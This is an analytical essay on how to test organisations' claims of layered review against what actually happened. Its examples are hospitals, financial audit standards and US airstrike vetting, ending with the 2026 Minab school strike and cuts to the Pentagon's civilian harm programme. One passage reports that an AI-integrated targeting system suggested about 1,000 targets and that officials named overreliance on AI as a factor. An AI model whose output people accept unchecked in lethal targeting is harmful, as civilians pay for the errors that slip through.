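# Claims of layered review checked against outcome records: airstrikes, hospitals, banks and AI developers

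## What does it mean to check a claim of layered review?

In a layered review, an action must pass several separate checks before it goes ahead. Surgical teams confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation before the first cut. Banks screen new customers and then their payments. In air forces, intelligence officers, lawyers and commanders review a proposed target. AI developers describe a similar process for releasing new models. Some of these checks are safety gates, meaning that whoever runs them should be able to stop or delay the action, not just record a result.

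When something goes wrong, or when the public fears that it will, organisations often answer by describing their process: "We check every case before anyone acts." The sentence may be perfectly true. Testing it means keeping apart four things that go by the name of "the process" or "the record" in ordinary talk:

- The **stated process** is the review as the organisation describes it in policies and public statements. It can change without readers noticing: AI developers' own revision notes left 64% of the material changes to their safety policies unidentified, on the strict standard that Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, applied.
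- The **process record** is the organisation's own paperwork saying that someone did a step.
- **Practice** is what people did, as far as observers, video, system logs or interviews can establish it.
- The **outcome record** is evidence of what happened afterwards, such as deaths, complications, laundered money or incidents.

### Four questions inside one assurance

Someone who hears "we check every case" will probably believe four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the step exists, that staff perform it, that it catches errors, and that fewer people are harmed because of it.

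| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Does the step exist? | Policies, forms, job descriptions, software settings |
| Is it performed? | Observation, video, system logs, interviews with the people who do the work |
| Does it catch errors? | Counts of errors stopped and errors missed, from repeating the check or putting known faults through it |
| Does harm fall as a result? | Rates of injury or loss, compared with an estimate of the rate without the step |

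Health researchers use a similar list. Avedis Donabedian, whose framework dominates the measurement of hospital quality, divided measures into structure, process and outcome. *Conceptual Framework for a New Tool for Evaluating the Quality of Diabetes* explains that structural measures concern whether systems and the right people are in place. *Improvement Science in Anaesthesia* describes process measures as records of whether staff completed an action, and outcome measures as records of the results of care. Donabedian's scheme has no separate place for whether a check catches errors, so a completed check counts as good process even if the person doing it would have missed a glaring mistake.

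An invented clinic shows how the questions can have different answers. Before each procedure, two nurses must confirm the patient, the drug and the dose, and both must sign a form. In one year the clinic performs 1,000 procedures and files a signed form for each. An outside team watches every procedure on camera and sees the nurses do the check for 600 of them. Twelve patients are injured that year.

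An outsider can conclude from the forms that the step exists and that staff reliably produce a form. Without the video, the forms would also be some evidence that the nurses did the check, since a signature usually has some connection with the act. However, the video shows no check for 400 forms. A few may have an innocent explanation (perhaps the nurses confirmed the dose in the corridor, off camera), but the clinic now has to provide it.

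The team saw 600 checks in 1,000 cases, a performance rate of 60%. It could calculate that rate only because it watched every case. The denominator is the number of cases in which a failure could have occurred, and a count of checks means little without it. If the team had watched only 600 cases and seen a check in each, the count would still be 600, but the team would have found full compliance in those cases and learned nothing about the other 400. The total of 1,000 also depends on the clinic's list of cases being complete, and it excludes any patients whom staff treat without opening a file.

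Nothing so far shows whether the check catches errors. The nurses could have stopped 40 wrong doses in those 600 checks, or none. Suppose pharmacists then review the same 600 cases, and the nurses and pharmacists together find 30 wrong doses, 20 of which the nurses had stopped. The check then caught two thirds of the known errors. The true share may be lower, because nurses and pharmacists can overlook the same mistake.

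The clinic's twelve injuries in 1,000 cases are a rate of 1.2%, but without the check the rate might have been twice as high or exactly the same. Comparing checked cases with unchecked ones helps a little. If six injuries occurred among the 600 checked cases and six among the 400 others, the rates are 1.0% and 1.5%, which looks encouraging. But nurses may skip the check mainly in emergencies, when patients are in more danger anyway. The counts are also so small that moving one injury from the unchecked group to the checked group would make the rates about 1.2% and 1.25%. Some of the twelve injuries may have causes unrelated to drugs, such as a fall from a trolley, which a dose check can't prevent.

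Even a check that catches errors may not lower the injury rate. A pharmacist might have caught the same errors later, most of the errors might be harmless, or the check might delay urgent treatment. A drop in injuries also doesn't show that nurses did the checks or that the checks helped. If a clinic bought better infusion pumps, injuries might fall even in a year when its nurses skipped every check.

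### How auditors grade the evidence

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they examine a company's controls, the internal checks that should prevent or detect errors and fraud in its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies. Under its standard *AS 2201*, the auditor tests a control's design and operation separately. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the control could prevent or detect a material error if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as prescribed. To test the operation, the auditor checks whether the control runs that way and whether the person running it has that competence and authority. A safety gate likewise needs a reviewer who has the authority to hold things up as well as the ability to spot problems.

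The standard also ranks types of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, these are asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control, which means that the auditor carries it out again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Documents can be better evidence than observation when they hold traces of someone having done the work, such as the matched invoices, queries and corrections in a payment file. Video exposed the clinic's forms, but a tick and two signatures hold almost no such traces. Observers see only what happens while they are present, and staff may behave better when watched. The case for ranking re-performance highest is clearer, because the auditor can learn whether the check gave the right answer only by repeating it.

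Auditors in this tradition give little weight to an organisation's own assurance. The earlier US standard, published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2004 and since replaced, barred auditors from using self-assessments by the people who perform a control, because those people lack the necessary objectivity.

Under the current standard, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. A few dozen videos of skipped checks would disprove the clinic's claim to check every case, but it would take more than a few dozen videos of careful nurses to establish it. A control can lapse occasionally and still count as effective, so finding that nurses did 990 of 1,000 checks would be very different from finding that they did 600.

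Perhaps the most useful rule is that the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that an error will get through and on how large the error could be, not on whether one already has. By that standard, a clinic with an unworkable check has a serious defect even if no one has been injured.

### Barriers with holes

*Human error* (2000), a paper for doctors by the psychologist James Reason, explains how a defect can sit harmlessly in an organisation for years. It compares the organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, an image now well known among safety researchers. The slices are alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and pilots, and written procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally hurts nobody, because another slice stops the hazard. Harm occurs when holes in many slices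 line up for a moment, letting the hazard through.

Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts and procedures that nobody can follow, come from earlier decisions by managers, designers and procedure writers. They can exist for years without causing harm, but an investigator can find them in advance, whereas a particular slip usually can't be predicted. An outsider can therefore examine a review process before anyone is harmed.

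*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model's first version to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. The planes came from "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's practice of placing one physical safeguard behind another, and the two men extended the idea to people and organisations. Critics say the model is too general and gives a simplistic view of accidents. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it, partly because high-risk industries keep using it. That seems a better argument that the model is useful than that it is accurate.

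For checking a claim of layered review, the Swiss cheese model is useful mainly as a warning against judging safety by the number of layers. Three checks described as independent may be safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they tend to miss the same problems. In Reason's account of Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another, so a single group of people weakened several layers in one episode.

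### Work as imagined and work as done

Two nurses may sign for a check they did not make because they are lazy or because the procedure doesn't fit the job, and safety researchers would first look into the procedure. They distinguish work as imagined, which is how people assume a job should go, from work as done, which is how it goes in a particular case or routinely. Hollnagel (2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* The gap is easy to close when people plan their own work, because they soon notice a mismatch and adjust. It is much harder to close when the planners work somewhere else, at another time, with partly outdated information. Most layered reviews are planned this way, with head office writing the procedure and other people carrying it out.

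Hollnagel adds that the gap may or may not be a problem. *Guideline developers are not the only experts*, an article on treating sepsis, describes experienced family doctors who do not always take a full set of vital signs from patients they can see are well enough to go home. Some of those patients would have had an abnormal reading but did not have sepsis and came to no harm. A rule requiring every measurement for everyone would send more of them for investigation. Some of the clinic's 400 missing checks could be of this sort, but a compliance rate cannot show whether they are, because it does not measure errors caught.

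Hollnagel uses the distinction to argue for a new approach to safety, centred on why work usually goes right, in place of an older one centred on failures. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that his picture of the older approach bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Their dispute is about the history and direction of the profession, and readers can accept that manuals and practice can differ without settling it. According to *Safety analysis over time*, airline investigators assume that their knowledge of practice is always partial, and even a discrepancy in the order in which mechanics replace bolts can prompt a detailed investigation.

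### When checking becomes the production of evidence

The sepsis article also quotes a complaint about the opposite pressure: "people want every box ticked. Because someone will audit it". *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, makes a general argument about this pressure. It describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as a practice familiar from company accounts spread to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power attributed the spread largely to political demands for accountability. Auditors cannot stand in every classroom or operating theatre, so they examine the systems by which an organisation supervises itself. The organisation responds by building systems that leave a trail an auditor can follow. In time, people can end up putting effort into the trail that should have gone into the work, and checking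 becomes a matter of producing evidence that checks were done.

The clinic's perfect set of forms fits this account well. A manager who expects an inspection has good reason to chase missing signatures, which would produce complete paperwork, but little reason to ask whether anyone looked at the dose.

But a well-run clinic would have it too, and Power's argument gives no way to tell the two apart from the forms alone. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in the book: its focus on Britain, the lack of a mechanism to explain why the effects persist, and a tendency to "sample on the dependent variable", which means picking cases because the effect has already shown up in them. Anyone who collects scandals to prove that review processes are empty makes the same mistake, since reviews that work seldom produce a scandal. Power's later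 work is more even-handed about auditing. In the model in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), audit trails can add value as well as subvert it.

### The case for process claims

Organisations have good reasons to describe their process. The harms a review should prevent may be so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that the review works. Harms may also take years to appear. The usual outcome measure in cancer care is five-year survival, according to *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, so a hospital's latest figures describe patients who fell ill at least five years earlier. Some outcomes are also confidential because they concern identifiable patients, bank customers or military operations. In such cases, an honest organisation may have only its process to show.

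Outcomes are hard to interpret even when available. Patients differ in age and in how ill they are, and *Composite measures of quality of health care* cautions that statistical adjustment may not fully account for these differences. According to *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare*, outcome measures are informative for a whole country but less so for a single hospital department or doctor, where process measures become more useful. Process measures also give staff something to act on. A nurse who learns that the ward gave antibiotics late knows what to change, which a rise in mortality alone would not show.

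This supports judging by process instead of outcome when someone has shown that the process leads to the outcome. Medical researchers have often shown this through experiments on individual patients, but the link can disappear in the scores that hospitals publish. In *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*, Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues (2021) looked for it in the figures that Dutch hospitals had to publish between 2011 and 2018 on breast cancer, colorectal cancer and hip replacement, with about 78 hospitals in an average year. Of 204 comparisons between a structure or process measure and an outcome measure, only 27 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about ten. Of those 27, 16 pointed in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite one. Measures with the strongest scientific backing did no better.

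The study is limited because several of its outcome measures did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and its yearly samples were barely large enough to detect modest effects. Salampessy and colleagues also stress that it does not refute the experiments. A hospital with many infections may respond by following the antibiotic guideline more strictly, so it could have good process scores and bad outcomes even though the antibiotics work. Some hospitals may also make their scores look better than their care. Still, a patient choosing between hospitals could have learned very little from the published process scores about where patients fared better.

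*Developing process measures in value-based healthcare* recommends measuring both process and outcomes, because measuring process alone can lead people to improve the wrong things, while measuring outcomes alone leaves them guessing at the cause. An organisation that cannot publish what happened to its patients, customers or targets can still provide stronger evidence than a policy document. It can let an outsider watch staff do the check, or give the outsider a sample of old cases to see whether the same errors turn up.

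## What did outside records show about the review of US airstrikes?

The US military has let outsiders see some of its review of airstrikes, though mostly under pressure. It admitted two reporters to the operations centre in Qatar that directs its air wars in the Middle East, and after lawsuits it released more than a thousand case files. The visit and the files concern the war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, where a US-led coalition began bombing in August 2014. President Barack Obama called the bombing "the most precise air campaign in history".

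Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) surveyed bomb sites in northern Iraq. Azmat Khan then spent years obtaining the military's files and wrote about them in a December 2021 New York Times series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints.

### How a strike wins approval

When officers have weeks or months to consider a target, the stated process runs roughly like this:

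1. **Positive identification.** The officer who can approve the strike needs "reasonable certainty" that the target performs some function for the enemy.
2. **Pattern of life.** Analysts study footage to learn who uses the place, at what times, and whether civilians are among them.
3. **Collateral damage estimate.** A computer model predicts civilian casualties from the pattern of life, the population density, the weapon and the type of building.
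4. **Precautions.** Planners can choose a smaller weapon, attack at night or fire a warning shot so that people can leave.
5. **Proportionality.** A commander weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The military gives no precise definition of "proportional". In practice, the officer had to believe reasonably that the toll was proportional, and it had to stay below a preset limit, the "noncombatant cutoff value".
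6. **Legal review.** This is the last official step, although a pilot can still abort if a civilian walks into view.

The later steps rely heavily on what analysts conclude about the target in the first two. If the analysts decide that nobody lives in a building, the model will predict few or no casualties, and the commander and the lawyer will review a strike that seems to endanger no one.

After the strike, a report of civilian deaths starts another review, called a credibility assessment. Aircrew file some of these reports, but more come from journalists, monitoring groups or social media. An assessor works through a checklist, looks for a matching strike in the coalition's logs and may then study video. The allegation counts as "credible" if the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties. The coalition published its conclusions monthly, often in one sentence per case.

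The military calls strikes planned in this way "deliberate". According to Khan's 2021 series, the overwhelming majority were instead "dynamic" strikes, in which a remote operations room, or strike cell, found a target and hit it within minutes or hours. Officers still had to identify the enemy and judge the danger to civilians, but they could replace the full damage estimate with a quick judgement from a video feed, especially when friendly troops were in danger. Some analysts scanned an area for civilians for only 11 seconds.

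Soldiers under fire can't wait weeks for a working group, so a faster version makes sense. But both versions go by the same names, so to an outsider, a statement that officers assess the pattern of life before a strike could refer to a month of footage or a few seconds of it.

More planning time did not reliably prevent mistakes, either. At the sites Khan visited, the military had mistaken civilians for fighters as often in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. These counts don't show that planning is useless, because they don't include the total number of strikes of each kind.

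### A survey of 103 airstrikes

To work out what share of airstrikes killed civilians, Khan and Gopal also had to count the strikes that killed none. They picked three areas of Nineveh Province that ISIS had controlled: the centre of Shura, a small town that most residents had left during the heaviest fighting; the centre of Qaiyara, a larger suburban town; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites in those areas that they could identify as hit by an airstrike during ISIS rule.

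They went street by street and used satellite images from before and after to find damage they might have missed. They left out buildings that ground fighting or vengeful neighbours had destroyed. At each site they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and for traces of ISIS, such as weapons and literature. They also mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived. They sought confirmation of every civilian death from health officials, security forces or local administrators.

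The Iraqi air force was bombing the same areas, so the reporters also had to establish who had bombed each site. They gave the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 sites to US Air Force analysts, who compared them with the coalition's log. The analysts classed a site as probably hit by the coalition if it lay within 50 metres of a logged strike. Khan and Gopal had found errors in the log, so they thought this limit too strict and repeated the calculation with a limit of 600 metres.

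| Sites counted | Airstrikes | Airstrikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | about one in five | 75 |

The total of 75 comes from an interview the two reporters gave to Airwars, a London-based group that monitors reports of civilian harm. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate in the survey was 31 times as high.

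In about a third of the deadly strikes, civilians had been near a real ISIS target. In about half, the reporters could find no ISIS target nearby. Khan later acknowledged that without the military's intelligence, a reporter on the ground could not be sure what the aircrew had meant to hit.

The survey also tested the coalition's strike log. An Air Force captain who assessed casualty reports told the reporters that investigators had the coordinates of every coalition strike. But the log put the nearest strike 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, though the coalition itself had uploaded a video of a direct hit on the plant. A spokesman replied that he could report only "what the strike log shows". Such errors matter because the coalition's most common reason for rejecting an allegation was that it had no record of a strike at that time and place.

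### How far does the sample generalise?

Khan and Gopal argue their rate is probably too low. The sample left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians. It also ended before December 2016, when a rule change let more ground commanders call in strikes. Gopal added that the coalition had better informants in these areas than in places such as Anbar Province, because the dominant local tribe had long worked with US forces. The families of ISIS members had fled or were in camps, so the count leaves out any of their children who were killed. The people still living there, if anything, leaned towards the government.

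These are good reasons to think the survey undercounted deaths in the three areas, but they give less support for applying its rate to the whole country. The survey covered built-up places, while the coalition's 14,000 airstrikes presumably included many on vehicles and fighting positions away from homes. The survey also identified strikes by the damage they left, so it probably missed some that hit fighters in the open.

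The share of airstrikes that killed civilians varied a lot within the sample. In central Qaiyara it was 13 of 40, almost one in three. If about 21 of all 103 strikes killed civilians, the rate in the other two areas was about one in eight.

The three areas surveyed were probably deadlier than the average target. If one in five of the 14,000 strikes across Iraq killed civilians, there were 2,800 deadly strikes. In the survey, deadly strikes attributed to the coalition killed an average of about 3.5 civilians each, which would imply nearly 10,000 deaths across Iraq. Airwars estimated in October 2017 that coalition strikes had killed up to 3,000 Iraqi civilians. It warned that this figure might be much too low, but it would have to have missed more than two thirds of the deaths for the survey's rates to hold across the country.

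The small sample size matters less. Six deadly strikes in a random sample of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 37%, and even the low end of that range is about 15 times the coalition's figure.

The best evidence against the official count doesn't depend on the ratio of 31. The survey found 43 dead civilians in central Qaiyara, while the coalition had acknowledged one in or near the town. Some of the 43 may have died in Iraqi strikes. But at least 21 people in the sample died within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's log, and the coalition had acknowledged none of them. Many of these deaths had never entered the review. A strike killed two children, aged eight and five, in one Qaiyara house, and nobody had reported it. More careful assessment can't close this coverage gap, because the assessors never see the missing cases.

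The coalition rejected this kind of criticism in general terms. Its former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, wrote in September 2017 that outside reports were "vastly inflated" and that critics could not make the detailed assessments the coalition made. But Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air forces, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth would take both the view from the air and interviews on the ground. More than a month before publication, the reporters sent the coalition names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for the deaths closest to logged strikes. Three weeks after publication, they had received no answer about those deaths.

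### A careful strike on the wrong house

In September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing the wife, daughter, brother and nephew of Basim Razzo, an account manager for a telecommunications company. The coalition posted a video of the strike online that day and called the target a car-bomb factory, though internally it had identified the houses as an ISIS headquarters. This was a deliberate strike, and a senior intelligence officer told Khan that a headquarters had to meet one of the highest standards of evidence.

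Khan and Gopal later obtained part of the military's internal report. An informant had apparently passed on old information about a former military compound next door to the houses and confused the two. A drone then filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes. Analysts saw no weapons, but the report noted that ISIS did not openly brandish weapons. They saw men opening a gate for visitors, which was consistent with a headquarters. They took the absence of women and children outside as further support, although women in ISIS-held Mosul rarely went out and the drone filmed mostly in the afternoon heat.

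Everything the analysts saw was about as likely at a private home as at a headquarters, so another 95 minutes of the same footage would have added little. The analysts carried out this step, but it had almost no chance of catching the error because ordinary behaviour probably could not have cleared the family.

The investigators found "no evidence indicating carelessness or bad faith" and concluded that the targeting process "remains sound". The first finding may well be right, but it doesn't show that the process is sound, since careful people can carry out a check that doesn't work. The credibility assessment worked better. Within six weeks of the strike, an assessor had judged the reported deaths credible, but the coalition then left them out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman called "an administrative oversight".

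### What the military's own files contained

By December 2021 Khan had obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 credibility assessments, covering strikes from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 allegations credible, about one in six. Khan visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others in Iraq and Syria. For 35 of the credible cases, Khan could find the exact point of impact and interview survivors or witnesses.

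These files can't show how often strikes kill civilians, because each of them starts with a report that one did. They are much better evidence of how the review goes wrong, and of what the military understood about it afterwards. Khan's series compares causes in the military's credible cases with causes at the sites Khan visited:

| Cause | In the military's credible cases | At the sites Khan visited |
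|---|---|---|
| The military mistook civilians for the enemy | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| The military did not notice civilians | about a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three quarters of deaths and injuries |
| The bomb set off other explosives | nearly a third of deaths and injuries | half of deaths and injuries |

The causes overlap, and the right-hand column is based on only a few dozen sites. Still, one would expect the gap for mistaken identity, because a crew that bombs a family believing they are fighters will normally report dead fighters, and the video will seldom reveal the mistake. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, had warned of this undercount with a colleague in a footnote to an official study in 2018.

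The files also contain examples of the safeguards working. In one strike on an ISIS mortar in Mosul, the operators twice called off the release of a weapon because civilians had come into view. On the next attempt, a man pushing a cart walked into the area after they had fired, and shrapnel killed him. Cases in which someone entered the target area at the last moment made up more than half of those the military judged credible but only 10% of the casualties it acknowledged. These cases fit the official picture of rare and unavoidable accidents, but the incidents with more casualties mostly had other causes.

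In another case, in March 2016, officers were vetting a suspected chemical-weapons plant in Yabisat, an industrial district of Mosul. Drone footage showed ten children playing near the target. The officers classed them as "transient", meaning that they were only passing through by day, and concluded that a strike at night would be safe. A representative of the US Agency for International Development objected that parents in a war zone would be unlikely to let children stray far from home, so the families probably lived there. The military officials dismissed the objection and approved the strike, which killed 21 members of an extended family at dinner.

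The review in Yabisat included someone who had a different view of the evidence and correctly objected. But that person could not stop the strike, so the step served only as advice. The later assessment recorded the warning and recommended a full investigation of how analysts had judged the pattern of life. It also concluded that the strike had "fully complied" with the law of war.

### How the military investigated itself

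Assessors visited the site of a strike in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They recommended full investigations in at most 25 of the 216 credible cases, or fewer than 12%. The command that had approved a strike often examined it too. None of the files contained a finding of wrongdoing, and only about a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson.

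Without witnesses, assessors relied heavily on video. After a strike in January 2017 on a supposed base for foreign fighters in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul, they had 82 seconds of footage, which showed no dead civilians, and they rejected the allegation that civilians had died. In September 2020, after years of questions from Khan, the Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had killed 16 civilians. In another case, an officer heard that a strike had hit a funeral and searched the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery, but the bomb had killed 11 mourners as they sat outside the family's home.

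When the military accepted an allegation as credible, its death count depended heavily on whether outsiders had already investigated at the site. Journalists or other outside groups had done so in roughly 37% of these cases, and the official death tolls there were close to theirs. In the rest, Khan found almost twice as many dead as the military had acknowledged. The widest gap was in Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet that US forces bombed in July 2016. After a full investigation, the military concluded that between seven and 24 civilians had died, while Khan documented more than 120 civilian deaths.

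These findings match older ones. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *In Search of Answers*, written with a human rights institute at Columbia Law School, covers 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators regularly interviewed military witnesses. But they inspected the site in 16% of the investigations and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020). *In Search of Answers* also cites an unpublished Defense Department study of cases in Afghanistan in which ground forces later found civilian casualties. In 90% of those cases, the first assessment from the air had missed those casualties.

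The percentages are higher than in Khan's files, partly because these were formal investigations rather than initial assessments. The study also concluded that the military can investigate well when it tries. After a strike in western Mosul in March 2017, a US team inspected the ruins twice and found that the bomb had detonated explosives inside the building. The military then accepted responsibility for more than 100 civilian deaths.

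Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, responded to Khan's findings. He said that investigators may be unable to visit a site or interview people in hostile territory, and that ISIS hid among civilians and used them as shields. He added that a strike's legality depends on the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest mistake is not in itself a reason for discipline. He conceded that "confirmation bias is a real concern", meaning the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

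The point about access is fair for ISIS territory during the war, but it doesn't explain why the military seldom went back afterwards, when Khan could. It also doesn't fully explain the older study, which includes years when the United States had large ground forces in both Afghanistan and Iraq. His legal point is reasonable too, but it concerns blame, and a lawful, blameless strike can still be evidence that the check before it failed.

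The lack of ground evidence is also harder to accept because the official conclusions were so confident. A Yemeni human rights group presented research on 12 US attacks in Yemen, for which it had conducted nearly 70 interviews and often visited the sites soon after the attacks. Central Command replied in April 2021 that it was confident each airstrike had hit its intended targets "and nothing else", apart from incidents already acknowledged, according to The Intercept's *Human Rights Groups Call on Pentagon to Reinvestigate Civilian Deaths in Yemen*. In 2017 Central Command reportedly had two full-time staff to assess such claims for Yemen, Syria and Iraq together.

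The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, took a more favourable view of the process before a strike. In May 2021 it found that Central Command and its subordinate commands had followed military doctrine and their own procedures for selecting and striking targets. But it also found that the records of civilian casualties kept after strikes were incomplete and inconsistent. The audit does not really contradict Khan's reporting, because the auditors checked whether officers had followed the procedure, while Khan went to the site to find out whether it had produced the right answer. Khan's approach is much closer to repeating the check, the type of test that financial auditors trust most.

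Lewis argues that elaborate review can even allow riskier strikes. A former senior official in the campaign said the review served as a "psychological veneer" for the people involved, who could tell themselves that they had followed the process and that sometimes bad things happened.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base or, by some accounts, inside its compound.

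Outsiders found a likely explanation within days. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial images to suggest that the school was hit in a precise strike on the base, and that the targeting information may have been out of date. A week later, a US official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and a formal investigation had begun (Michigan Public, 2026).

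The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, gives the most specific account of the error. The military had classified the site as a naval facility, but it had become a school. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so for almost seven years the correction sat where the people choosing targets would not come across it.

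Under the stated process, intelligence officers should use newer imagery to update and verify old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three people told CNN the targeting software displayed alerts about outdated intelligence, and that repeated warnings to recheck it were ignored for "expediency".

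Both stories may be true, but they describe different failures. If the only problem was the unlinked note, the reviewers lacked a fact, and connecting two computer systems would help. If the alerts also appeared, the reviewers knew that the information was old and carried on. Someone would then need the time to recheck old targets and the authority to hold them back until that was done, which better data would not provide. Other details are also unsettled. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one person told reporters the building was on the approved list as a factory, while another thought officials might have mistaken it for a nearby arms depot.

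### Did AI cause the error?

The role of AI is also in dispute. The military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that incorporates Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Earlier reports cited by The Decoder say the two together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a more limited role for Claude, saying it does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

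*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor, quotes former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts for failing to recognise changes in satellite images and for either missing public information about the school or not adding it to the database. Bloomberg later reported, in September 2026, that officials involved in the internal review named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. Erfan (2026) summarises the Bloomberg report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates the officials' account by naming only AI.

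On this evidence, AI probably did not create the original error, since the wrong classification was already there in 2019. But it could have made the error harder to catch. If analysts needed an hour to recheck each target, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, and a system that suggests targets faster does not by itself give analysts more time to check them. Staff may also have assumed that the software had already checked the data. Nobody outside the military can yet tell whether either happened in Minab.

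Investigators submitted their findings on the strike to Central Command in April 2026, but the Pentagon had still not published them by 20 September. An official said the findings needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to Egypt Independent. AP (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. As of June, the most the United States had said officially was that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

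Almost everything known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency or blame another. A few routine records would resolve much of the uncertainty: the date of the last image anyone examined, the software's log of its alerts and who dismissed them, and the file the approving commander saw. Estimating an error rate would require checking a sample of the other targets from the same list. In hindsight, a single note from 2019 also looks more conspicuous than it would have been among thousands of others.

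### Cuts to the work on civilian harm

In August 2022 the military adopted an action plan on civilian harm aimed at many of these problems, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by September 2025. One objective was to reduce mistaken identification and confirmation bias, partly by training "red teams" to argue against a planned strike. Others were to better understand the civilian surroundings of a target, set standards for investigations, and create a single database of civilian harm.

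The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May that six or seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 (the report's main text and appendix differ on the number). In February 2025, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to eliminate or sharply reduce the centre that supported the programme. The military had not fully completed any objective by the September 2025 deadline. As of April 2026, the Secretary of Defense had not announced a decision on the proposals, but much of the programme had stopped anyway. Its steering committee had not met since December 2024, staff had left or moved to other jobs, and the Army had ended its funding for the database and for red-team instructors.

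The database was due to enter use on 1 October 2025 but never did. It may have been further from ready than that date suggests, since the inspector general says both that it was on schedule in February and that user testing found it unusable. The old assessment forms had no boxes for the specific causes of an error, and many records were incomplete, so Khan's team had to read hundreds of cases and classify them by hand. A shared database with standard entries would have let the military count its own mistakes by type, and might have given later investigators better records to request.

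Units also reported their progress on the programme in an online tool, but a Pentagon policy official told the inspectors that its data were incomplete and inaccurate. Officials then refused the inspectors access to it. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the entries, but gave the inspectors no further evidence. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office had recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and measure the plan's effects, but the Pentagon did not agree. So even if the Pentagon had completed all 133 actions, it would have had no agreed way to tell whether fewer civilians were dying as a result.

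The claim that these cuts contributed to the Minab strike rests on Bloomberg's sources. The inspectors' report can't establish a link because their work ended in September 2025, five months before the strike. It does contain a warning from officials on the Joint Staff and in the regional commands that cutting the staff and money would raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes.

The Pentagon accepted little of the criticism. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote in December 2025 that the department was complying with the law. He said it had appointed the senior civilian official that the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. Colby saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, but said that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities and that a review of it would finish by the end of 2026. The inspector general left both of the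 report's recommendations open. The law requires the official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it, and the appointment alone does not show that either has been done.

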